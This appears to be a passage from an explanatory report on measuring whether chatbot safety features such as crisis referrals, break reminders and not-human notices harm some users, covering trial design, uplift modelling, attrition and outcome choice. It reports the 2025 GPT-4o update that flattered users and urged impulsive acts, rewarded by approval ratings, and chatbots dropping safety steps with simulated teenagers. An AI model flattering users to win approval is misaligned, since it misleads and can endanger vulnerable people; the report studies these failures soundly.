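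This is a form of uplift that applies to moments as well as people, and *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) adapts meta-learners to estimate it. An estimate could show, for instance, that break reminders help in the afternoon but upset people at 3 a.m. But the estimate depends on how often the trial sent reminders. Qian and colleagues explain that people who get four messages a day may start to ignore them, while the same message every other day might still work. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) therefore interprets the effect as a guide to whether to send messages more or less often than the trial did.

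Repeated randomisation can also provide evidence about one person, which an ordinary trial cannot. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing someone's treated and untreated periods can give an unbiased estimate of their own average effect. The simple comparison works if the person's response is stable over time and one period's treatment does not affect the next. Otherwise, researchers need to model the trends or carry-over effects. Randomising reminders over many nights could identify a person whom they harm on average, but not the particular nights when they did harm.

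Measuring an effect for one person takes many randomized decisions. With 210 decisions split evenly, and an outcome that occurs about half the time, the smallest detectable effect is about 20 percentage points by the usual rule of thumb. Real products may offer far fewer chances to randomize. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of review exercise on 25 psychotherapy students who practised with simulated patients. The median student had seven random assignments, fewer than two for each kind of exercise. In *MemUse* (2026), a four-month study of chatbot memory, users averaged 47 sessions but only about six in each condition.

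The trial by Louie and colleagues also shows the risk of relying on immediate reactions. Students rated an exercise that combined AI feedback with detailed reflection 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the simplest exercise. Yet in their next session, they used strong questions less, one of the skills the researchers measured. Likewise, a user might welcome a break reminder but sleep no better. If decisions come too close together, several reminders can also fall within the period over which researchers measure one outcome. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) addresses this problem. Its examples include a trial for people giving up smoking that randomised every minute for ten days.

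Micro-randomisation is a poor fit for crisis referrals because crises are rare and the effects of a referral may last for weeks. A company could combine micro-randomisation with one-time assignment, as Qian and colleagues describe for BariFit, a weight-loss programme that assigned some features once and others daily. For example, the company could assign each user to a group with or without break reminders for the whole trial, and randomly vary the timing for those who get them.

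### Spillover between users and products

A trial also depends on the holdout going without the safeguard, which is uncertain when people use several assistants. Suppose 30% of distressed users in the holdout get an equivalent safeguard from a rival product. The share of the holdout doing well falls from 30% to 27%, so the measured harm is 7 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about twice as many users. Users who dislike the safeguard may also leave for the rival, so the company should keep surveying people after they stop using its product.

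Chen and colleagues had less of this problem because most of their patients were rural and had little experience of AI. They worried more that doctors might learn from patients who had used the chatbot and then treat other patients differently. To test this, they first assigned 117 doctors to see some patients with chatbot access and 62 doctors to see only patients without it. They then randomised access among the first group's patients. Patients without access had similar outcomes with either group of doctors. But only about one in twelve of the first group's patients in the trial had used the chatbot, so the result may not hold where use is common.

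An assistant's developer could use the same design in schools. Some schools would have no safeguard, and in the others a random half of students would have it. Comparing students without the safeguard in the two kinds of school would show whether it affected the classmates of students who had it. With business customers, the developer may not be able to randomise individual users. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that everyone on the same contract must have the same features.

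Assigning whole groups requires more users than assigning individuals, because people in a group tend to have similar outcomes. The required sample is usually multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. Gellad and colleagues assumed ρ = 0.01 and eight patients per practice, which increases the required sample by only 7%. With the same ρ and 200 users per school, a trial would need three times as many users.

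### A model that changes during the trial

Developers update their models often, and an update can change a safeguard without anyone editing it. A trial that ran through such a change would be testing two different interventions. Chen and colleagues sent the same patient messages to six widely used models. Among replies that discussed medication, the share that recommended it without any caution ranged from 10% to 56% across the models, and it differed even between models from the same developer.

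If an update reaches both arms at once, the comparison remains fair, but the average result may not match the safeguard's effect under either version. Suppose a safeguard harms distressed users by 10 points before an update and helps them by 2 points afterwards. If half of the users met each version, the trial would show an average harm of 4 points. An update that reaches one arm first is worse, because analysts cannot separate its effect from the safeguard's.

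The simplest remedy is to keep both arms on the same model until the trial ends, but the company may then have to delay improvements, including safety fixes. Otherwise it should update both arms together, record which version each user had when the safeguard first fired, and estimate uplift separately for each version. It should also plan for changes outside its control. Gellad and colleagues had to shorten their main follow-up from six months to four because the health system was replacing its records software.

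A trial's results can also go out of date. An uplift model fitted to last year's assistant may be wrong about which users a safeguard harms in this year's version, so a company that withholds a safeguard from some users needs to keep testing that decision on a small random sample.

### People who never use the feature

Some features have an effect only if users choose them. In the hospital trial, patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access, or 17.1%. The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. If it affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the effect among them was

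4.6 / 0.171 = 27 points

This is nearly six times the effect of the offer, although Chen and colleagues describe the ratio as roughly five. The calculation would exaggerate the chatbot's effect if the offer influenced patients in other ways, which is possible because the hospital also sent a message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit.

Partial take-up can distort an uplift ranking. Suppose that a company offers an optional feature to two groups:

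| Users | Share who use it when offered | Effect on those who use it (points) | Uplift from the offer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40% | −10 | −4 |
| Older | 10% | −30 | −3 |

A model fitted to who was offered the feature would rank younger users as the more harmed group, even though the feature does three times as much damage to older people who use it. In the hospital, younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors used the chatbot more. Their greater willingness to try it could easily show up in an uplift model as a greater response to its advice.

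Which column matters depends on the decision. If the company is deciding whom to invite, the effect of the offer is the right measure, because it accounts for most people declining. If the company plans to switch the feature on for everyone, the effect on users is more relevant, but it is estimated only for people who chose the feature, and those who declined might respond differently. This estimate is also much less precise, because with 10% take-up, a chance error of 1 point in the effect of the offer becomes an error of 10 points in the effect on users.

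When a feature is opt-in, analysts also cannot tell who in the holdout would have accepted it. Deng and colleagues reduce the resulting noise by comparing people who decline the feature with similar people in the holdout. They assume the feature does not affect people who decline it, so they treat any difference as chance and use it to correct the main estimate. In one experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The assumption is doubtful for Trusted Contact, because asking users to name someone may lead them to think about whom to call, even if they decline.

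### When nobody may go without the safeguard

A company may be unable to withhold a crisis referral from anyone, because the law requires the referral or because staff believe a mistake could lead to a death. Legal limits on experiments are common elsewhere too. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) notes that an online shop testing different prices on different customers could be accused of price discrimination, so shops may randomise by product instead. Safety teams can likewise keep a safeguard for everyone and vary how it works.

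| What varies | Example | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A standard or a gentler referral | Which wording is better for each group? | Whether either is better than none |
| Timing | A break reminder after one hour or two | Does an earlier reminder work better? | Whether reminders help at all |
| Threshold | A referral at a risk score of 60 or 80 | Does it help users who score between 60 and 80? | Its effect on users who score above 80 |
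| Intensity | One referral or several | Do the repeats help? | The effect of the first referral |

Wording is the easiest to change, but it may make little difference. *Data-Driven Implementation Trials* (Xie, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. In three experiments over eight months, doctors responded about equally to alerts about patients who smoked, whether the alerts emphasised money, medical evidence or regulations. Rewording an alert about flu vaccination also changed little. The hospital then removed that alert's dismissal button and stopped showing it in areas where staff carry out procedures. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, with no drop in vaccination orders.

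If distressed users do 6 points better with the gentler of two referral wordings, the gentler wording might have reduced a harm from 10 points to 4, or increased a benefit from 4 points to 10. The company should adopt it in either case, but it would not know whether the referral still harms those users.

Changes in intensity can have larger effects. Xie, Franklin and colleagues also describe a trial in 30 children's clinics that encouraged doctors to discuss safe gun storage and give parents a free lock. Doctors did both in 22% of visits at clinics with only a prompt in the medical record, and in 49% at clinics that also received practical support. An assistant's developer could vary how many times the model repeats a referral after a user declines it, which Nepal and colleagues identified as an untested choice.

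Of the four options, only randomising the threshold compares users who get the safeguard with similar users who do not. Software would score every user's risk the same way, and the company would randomly assign each account one of two thresholds. The result would cover only users whose scores fall between the two thresholds, so it could not show whether the referral harms people at the highest risk. But a company has to set the threshold somewhere, and randomising within a range where its clinical advisers disagree withholds the referral only from people who might reasonably have gone without it.

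## Outcome measures that miss harm to users

A company can assign users perfectly at random and still miss harm, because an uplift model can detect harm only in the outcome it is fitted to. In the invented example, that outcome is whether a user is doing well after four weeks, which takes effort to find out. Ratings, clicks and return visits take almost no effort to collect, so a company may be tempted to use them instead.

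### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in automated evaluations. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage, and it trusted the evaluation and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

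User ratings had probably counted twice, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training signals and then used the same kind of data to judge the result. A model trained partly to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test, whether or not it is better for people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written just after the withdrawal, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

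A longer-term measure might not have revealed the harm. Four of the more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version. The version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault, so comparing the two could at best have shown that the new one was worse, not that both were harming people.

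An uplift model fitted to the ratings could have found users who disliked being flattered. But it would have counted a user as having benefited if he was delighted to hear that his delusion was a breakthrough. More data would have made the model's estimates more precise without correcting this error.

OpenAI has since changed what it measures. It promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

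Engagement still matters to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Why a useful break reminder looks like a loss

When OpenAI introduced break reminders, it wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. In usage data, the same drop would look like a loss. Suppose a fifth of an app's users chat late into the night, and a reminder cuts their use by 30 minutes a day and raises the share who sleep well by 6 percentage points. Everyone else ignores the reminder. Average use falls by 6 minutes a day, and an uplift model fitted to minutes of use would label the late-night users as harmed, so a company that acted on the model would switch off the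 reminder for the only users it helps.

Uplift modelling inherited usage as an outcome measure from marketing. Usage is a fair outcome for a retention campaign, because the business wants to prevent customers from leaving. For a safeguard, a drop in usage is ambiguous. A user who spends less time on the app may be asleep, or may have lost their only source of company at 3 a.m. Counting less use as a success would therefore be as unsafe as counting more use as one.

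OpenAI says it also tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This measure has the same weakness, since people return to things they depend on. Clicks on the reminder provide a little more information, because one of its two buttons reads "This was helpful." But a click records approval only at that moment, and someone who presses the other button to keep chatting may still go to bed earlier than usual.

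Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to distrust amount of use as a measure of wellbeing.

### Users who leave before anyone records the outcome

Even a company that measures wellbeing can miss users who were harmed, if they leave before it records their outcome. This loss of users from the data is called attrition, and it distorts the results most when the safeguard itself drives people away. In this version of the invented example, 30% of distressed users leave after getting the safeguard and 10% leave without it. All those who leave are doing badly, but the company does not know that.

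| Distressed users | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left, all doing badly | 300 | 100 |
| Stayed | 700 | 900 |
| Stayed and doing well | 200 | 300 |
| Doing well, as a share of those who stayed | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Doing well, as a share of all who started | 20% | 30% |

The true harm is 10 percentage points, but it appears to be only 4.8 among users who stay. If 40% left after getting the safeguard, the data would show no harm, and if half left, the safeguard would seem to help by 6.7 points. The average over all users is distorted too. If nobody else leaves, the safeguard appears to raise the share doing well by 4.3 points instead of 1.2, because so many unhappy users have left and are no longer counted.

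Counting everyone who leaves as doing badly would give the right answer here, but not for an app whose users leave because they feel better. Without assumptions about the missing users, the share doing well could be anywhere from 20% to 50% with the safeguard and from 30% to 40% without it. The safeguard's effect could therefore be anywhere from 20 percentage points of harm to 20 percentage points of benefit.

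Lee bounds narrow this range by adding an assumption and asking about fewer people. The economist David Lee developed them to study a job-training programme, where researchers could see wages only for people who had found work. Applied to the safeguard, the method takes these steps:

1. Assume that the safeguard may drive users away but never persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.
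2. The 700 who stay with the safeguard would then also have stayed without it. The 900 who stay without it include about 700 people of this kind and 200 whom the safeguard would have driven away.
3. Nobody knows which 200 these are, so try both extremes. If all 200 are doing well, the other 700 include 100 who are doing well, or 14.3%. If all 200 are doing badly, the other 700 include 300 who are doing well, or 42.9%.
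4. Compare both figures with the 28.6% who do well among those who stay with the safeguard.

The effect on people who would stay either way is therefore between −14.3 and +14.3 points. The range is narrower than before but still doesn't settle whether the safeguard helps or harms them. The general formula for the share to remove from the arm with fewer losses is

(s₀ − s₁) / s₀

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares of users who stay without and with the safeguard. Here it is (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.9, or 22.2%. An analyst can repeat the calculation within groups of users, and features that predict who will do well can tighten the range.

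Lee bounds leave out the people whom the safeguard drives away, who may matter most to a safety team. At the favourable end of the range, the safeguard helps those who stay by 14.3 points only because all 200 people it drives away would have done well without it and are now doing badly. If 100 of the 200 would have done well, the safeguard has no average effect on those who stay, and all the harm falls on people whose outcomes are missing.

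Departures are therefore worth analysing as a separate outcome. By the usual rule of thumb, 64 distressed users per arm are enough to detect a rise in departures from 10% to 30%, compared with 300 to detect the harm itself. A group that leaves much more often with the safeguard deserves further study, although leaving does not prove harm. The company could then pick 60 of the 300 missing users at random and pay them to answer a few questions. If all 60 replied, each answer would represent five missing users, and the estimate would no longer depend on guesses about those who left.

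### People who do not answer surveys

Surveys lose people in the same way, and they can miss harm even when response rates are equal in the two arms. Suppose that half of the 1,000 distressed users in each arm answer, and that 30% of those who answer are doing well in both arms, so the safeguard seems harmless. Suppose also that, counting everyone, 200 users are doing well with the safeguard and 300 without it. Then among the 500 in each arm who did not answer, 50 are doing well with the safeguard and 150 without it. If the same kinds of people answer in both arms, the safeguard reduces the share of nonrespondents who are doing well by 20 percentage points, even though the survey is accurate about the people who answered.

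The largest surveys can miss such people. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 about their hopes for AI and their experiences with it. Kirchner points out in *AI Use* that the results are somewhat biased because only AI users took part. The interviews left out anyone who had given up on AI after a bad experience. Anthropic also told people before they agreed to take part that it might publish their answers with identifying details removed, which could have put off some who had something painful to report.

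### Grading the chatbot instead of the user

A company can avoid surveys by grading what its chatbot writes. In October 2025, OpenAI said an update had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, counting as undesirable any reply that did not fully comply with its own guidelines. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that also grades responses. OpenAI's evaluations for users under 18, first published in August 2026, measure model behaviour too.

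Grading replies is quick, and it catches plainly dangerous ones before anyone reads them. But the grade depends on what experts believe helps people. If they believe every distressed user should get a referral, the safeguard in the invented example would score 100% while making distressed users worse off. The grade can also depend on which expert gives it, since clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with each other on 71–77% of judgments about whether a response was desirable. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that occasional snapshots based on metrics the company had picked were not enough, and called for measurements over time that show whether harm is falling.

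*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran every scenario with and without a safeguard, an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first and discourage emotional dependence.

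The instruction reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and it helped all 18 chatbots. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have missed how widely the effect varied by type of risk. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

Mock and colleagues also copied conversations at a chosen point and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the chatbot suggested outside help, for example, one copy accepted and another declined. This makes it possible to work out the instruction's effect for each kind of reply:

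| Simulated teenager | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts help | 19.9% | 12.7% | −7.2 |
| Declines help | 23.7% | 12.9% | −10.8 |

The safeguard, an instruction telling chatbots to encourage support from other people, seems to do more for teenagers who turn help down. This comparison is close to an uplift estimate, with chatbot failures as the outcome, but it is not quite fair because the instruction may have changed which conversations included an offer of help.

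Some of the failures also depend on an untested belief about what helps. In nine chatbots that save their reasoning, the researchers found replies where the chatbot noticed a risk but chose to skip or delay a step the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. The automated grader failed 68% of these replies. It may well have been right, since a suicidal teenager's refusal is a poor reason to drop the subject. But nobody knows whether real teenagers would have fared better if the chatbot had persisted, or would have closed the app.

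In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing a chatbot's reply. They simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, then continued the conversation both from that reply and from a calmer version of it. Over the next five turns, replies that followed the calmer version scored an estimated 0.41 points lower, and the difference did not shrink significantly.

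Simulation can thus show both branches of one conversation, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) in the notation of potential outcomes, which no trial with people can do. Because chatbots vary their replies at random, a reliable figure for one conversation would take many reruns. But Y here is the chatbot's behaviour, and i is a simulated user, who cannot lose sleep or neglect friends. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their users as approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients, and say that their framework is not meant to predict risk for individuals. The judge also read the earlier conversation, including the rewritten reply, when it scored the later replies, which may account for part of the improvement.

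The realism checks in both studies are encouraging but limited. In the audit, 27 clinicians rated most of the exchanges they saw as plausible or genuine, and the automated judge agreed with individual clinicians slightly better (a correlation of 0.49) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.41). No teenagers assessed whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. A company could sensibly use such tests to discard bad wordings and choose which groups to specify in advance for a trial, but it would still need the trial to learn whether a safeguard harms anyone.

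### Distress that users hide, and harm outside the product

Software can also scan what users write for signs of suicidal thoughts, and a company might take a drop in these signs as evidence that a safeguard works. The drop is misleading if the safeguard has taught users to hide their distress. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 distressed users have suicidal thoughts during a trial, and that the software detects 80% of those who state them plainly and 40% of those who only hint. Without the safeguard, all 400 state them plainly and the software flags 320. With the safeguard, half learn that plain statements bring up a helpline number, so they only hint. The software then flags 240 users, a quarter fewer, even though none of them feels better.

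Hints are harder for current systems to catch. Mock and colleagues examined chatbots' reasoning and found that the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern in 89% of cases after a simulated teenager had disclosed it fully, and in 79% after a partial disclosure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports on an investigation with more than 4,000 test prompts, in which ChatGPT failed to alert parents during some serious mental health conversations. So a low number of alerts is weak evidence that few teenagers are in trouble.

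False alarms can also make a change in the number of real cases look smaller than it is. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and says that detecting a useful share of these cases means accepting some false positives. If software caught 120 of the 150 and wrongly flagged 100 other people, a safeguard that halved the number of real cases would reduce the flags from 220 to 160, a drop of only 27%.

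A confidential questionnaire outside the chat is less prone to these problems if users trust it. That trust is hard to earn honestly, because researchers may have to act if they read that someone is in danger.

The worst harm may leave no trace in product data, because a usage log doesn't distinguish a user in hospital from one who has lost interest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI received an early warning in March 2025 through odd emails to its chief executive. At the time, its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress. We can't tell from case reports what would have happened to these people without ChatGPT. Researchers running a trial could ask participants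 for permission to check their health records or contact a relative, which would also reduce attrition.

### When outcomes disagree

Even with complete and honestly reported data, measuring different outcomes can identify different groups as harmed. In another invented case, a company tests a reminder that suggests calling a friend instead of chatting. The table shows the reminder's uplift in percentage points.

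| Users | Return daily | In a good mood | See friends weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | −8 | −4 | +6 |
| Everyone else | −2 | +1 | 0 |

The reminder harms both groups if harm is measured by daily visits, only lonely users if it is measured by mood, and nobody if it is measured by offline contact. Lonely users have a better mood but weaker ties to other people without the reminder, so a company that measured only mood would conclude that it should not show them the reminder.

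This conflict arose when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. When the company announced that it would permanently withdraw the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). Many of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold, and said they were losing something valuable. A satisfaction survey would have recorded them as harmed, while a measure of emotional dependence might have recorded some of them as the main beneficiaries. Neither measure is simply mistaken, because a user can be both less dependent and more unhappy.

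Safeguards can also conflict with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to stop it from assisting with risky behaviour could make users more dependent on it. Similarly, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues graded ten models on 809 measures in 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure.

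Whether a safeguard appears to harm users can also depend on when the company measures the outcome. A referral might upset someone tonight but lead to treatment next month, or it might calm them at first and make them less willing to confide in anyone later. In the deactivation trial, Zhao and colleagues found a larger difference in loneliness two weeks after the break than at its end. A company that follows users for longer will catch more delayed effects, but it will also lose track of more users.

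If the company combines the outcomes into a single score, the result depends on how it weights them. If mood and seeing friends count equally, the reminder gives lonely users a net gain of 2 points (−4 + 6). If mood counts twice as much, they have a net loss of 2 points (−8 + 6) and become a harmed group. The company could instead rank outcomes by severity, as the reanalysis of the kidney alerts did with death and dialysis, but few people would agree on whether a bad mood is worse than a week without friends. It could also ask lonely users which they would rather have. The company should publish its weights before the trial begins, because afterwards it could choose weights that make no group appear harmed.

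## Safeguards introduced for everyone at once

Many safeguards reach all of a product's users on the same day, because a law requires them or the company includes them in an update. This leaves no holdout group, and most of the available evidence comes from users' posts and expert opinion. Such evidence can suggest whom a safeguard might harm, but measuring the harm requires a comparison with people the change did not reach.

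### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several American states require AI companions to tell users that they are not human. New York's *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) covers every user. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires repeated reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, and these reminders must also suggest a break. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes similar laws in Oregon and Washington.

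| State | Adults | Minors | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Same as adults | November 2025 |
| California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours, with a break reminder | January 2026 |
| Oregon | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | Every three hours, with a break reminder | January 2027 |
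| Washington | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour, with no break reminder | January 2027 |

California went further in September 2026, enacting time limits for minors who use chatbots and a duty to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Supporters of reminders that a chatbot is not human argue that people start to treat it as human even when they know it is not. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), argued that a reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include these reminders.

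Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that requiring chatbots to remind users they aren't human may be useless or harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know they are talking to an AI. They and others had earlier studied nearly 600 Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika, according to Scientific American. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that these users formed long friendships and romances while fully aware that Replika was an AI.

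Reminders might even deepen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Reminders could also upset users, because some experience what other researchers call a "bittersweet paradox", taking comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is not a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect this distress to be worst for isolated people in emotional conversations. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage someone to attempt suicide to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

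The Replika posts are good evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, but they are poor evidence that knowing makes no difference, because people who stayed detached had little reason to write about their companion on a forum. If users already know, a reminder can affect them only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment. Bores expects the reminder to weaken an attachment, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that it will cause distress. Both effects could occur, perhaps even in the same user.

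Their closest evidence of distress comes from Replika users who described feeling suicidal when their companion behaved erratically or broke the illusion. A companion that suddenly acts like someone else probably shocks users more than a standard notice every three hours.

The wording may also matter. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said that New York's law requires platforms to tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion." That phrase appears in a bill on the New York State Senate's website, but the enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. A company can therefore comply without using the phrase that seems most likely to upset a lonely user.

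In uplift modelling terms, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo propose that isolated users in emotionally intense conversations are a harmed group. They have not measured the reminder's effect on that group, and they call for research to do so. Researchers would need to record how isolated people were before their first reminder. Laestadius told Kokal that studies of people in crisis are hard to run in a laboratory and hard to get past an ethics board. She would like chatbot companies to share the relevant data they hold and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are. Even where the law forbids withholding the reminder from some users, a company could randomise its wording.

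### Grief after an update

An update can also act as a safeguard by removing something that users valued. In February 2023, Replika blocked erotic roleplay with its companions after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less sycophantic.

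In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied both changes using 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products. They compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after, classifying posts by tone, main emotion, and mentions of loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope."

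A before-and-after comparison assumes that the posts would have stayed the same without the update. That is fairly safe here, since few other events could raise the share of negative posts by 25 percentage points in a month. It is much harder to infer from the posts what share of users were upset. Suppose a community has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, of which 130 are negative. Afterwards, 100 upset users write four extra negative posts each, and nobody else changes. Negative posts now make up 530 of 1,400, or 38%, the same rise as in the Replika community. Those 100 users could be a large or tiny share of the product's users.

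Not all negative posts express grief, either. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the switch, includes people who cried over a lost friend, but it also quotes a user who simply found that the new model reasoned badly. De Freitas and colleagues separated out expressions of loss partly for this reason, though they were classifying language and not diagnosing anyone.

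The reaction was stronger in the Replika community, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's change came without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, which might partly explain the difference. De Freitas also told Boles that the people who reacted may differ from others in ways the study could not measure, such as having fewer friends offline. An uplift model would need that information to identify the harmed group.

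These posts also concern the effect of taking something away. Someone who joined Replika in March 2023 had no erotic roleplay to lose, and might have been better or worse off with the restricted version than with the old one. The safeguard may therefore have harmed only existing users. If so, the company would have a reason to give them more notice or a gradual transition, but not to withhold the safeguard from newcomers.

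Several other studies have examined posts about the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users say they are in mourning and wish they had been able to say goodbye. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 30% concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and another 21% concerned organising the protest or users' rights and AI governance. A protest hashtag attracts people who want the model back, so neither collection can show how common their feelings were among ChatGPT users.

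*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgment that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the loudest protests come from the users who most needed the change's protection, though an abrupt withdrawal could still leave them worse off.

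OpenAI could learn more from its own records because it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it for good in February 2026. If losing the model caused distress, distress among paying users should have eased when the model returned and risen again when OpenAI withdrew it. A pattern that matched all three changes would be harder to attribute to other causes than a single rise in distress.

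Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was a more drastic safeguard. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarises an MIT Media Lab study that includes posts from the Character.AI community and four others. The study's central finding is that distress depends less on the technical change than on how users interpret it. Some believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. Users who thought the loss was reversible could get stuck trying to restore the old personality. These findings could help companies decide how to announce a change. But the study covers many kinds of loss, including users' own decisions to leave, and does not estimate how Character.AI's decision affected the minors who lost access.

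### Why complaints do not give a rate of harm

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people were harmed and how many were exposed, and complaints show neither number. Suppose 10,000 isolated users see a new reminder, and 100 of the users harmed by it complain to the company. If half of all harmed users complain, the reminder harmed 200 people, or 2%. If only one in 50 complains, it harmed 5,000, or 50%. The company cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth without contacting people who did not complain.

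Some complaints will also come from people who would have felt just as bad without the reminder. Other users who were harmed will close their accounts without complaining, and someone who felt lonely for an evening and then phoned a sister is unlikely to write in to praise the reminder. Complaints may also rise only because a newspaper has covered the subject.

Even detailed case reports of terrible harm have the same weakness. The young person's final message about joining a chatbot makes the danger Campos-Castillo describes more credible, but it cannot show how many people a reminder would push toward that harm or hold back from it.

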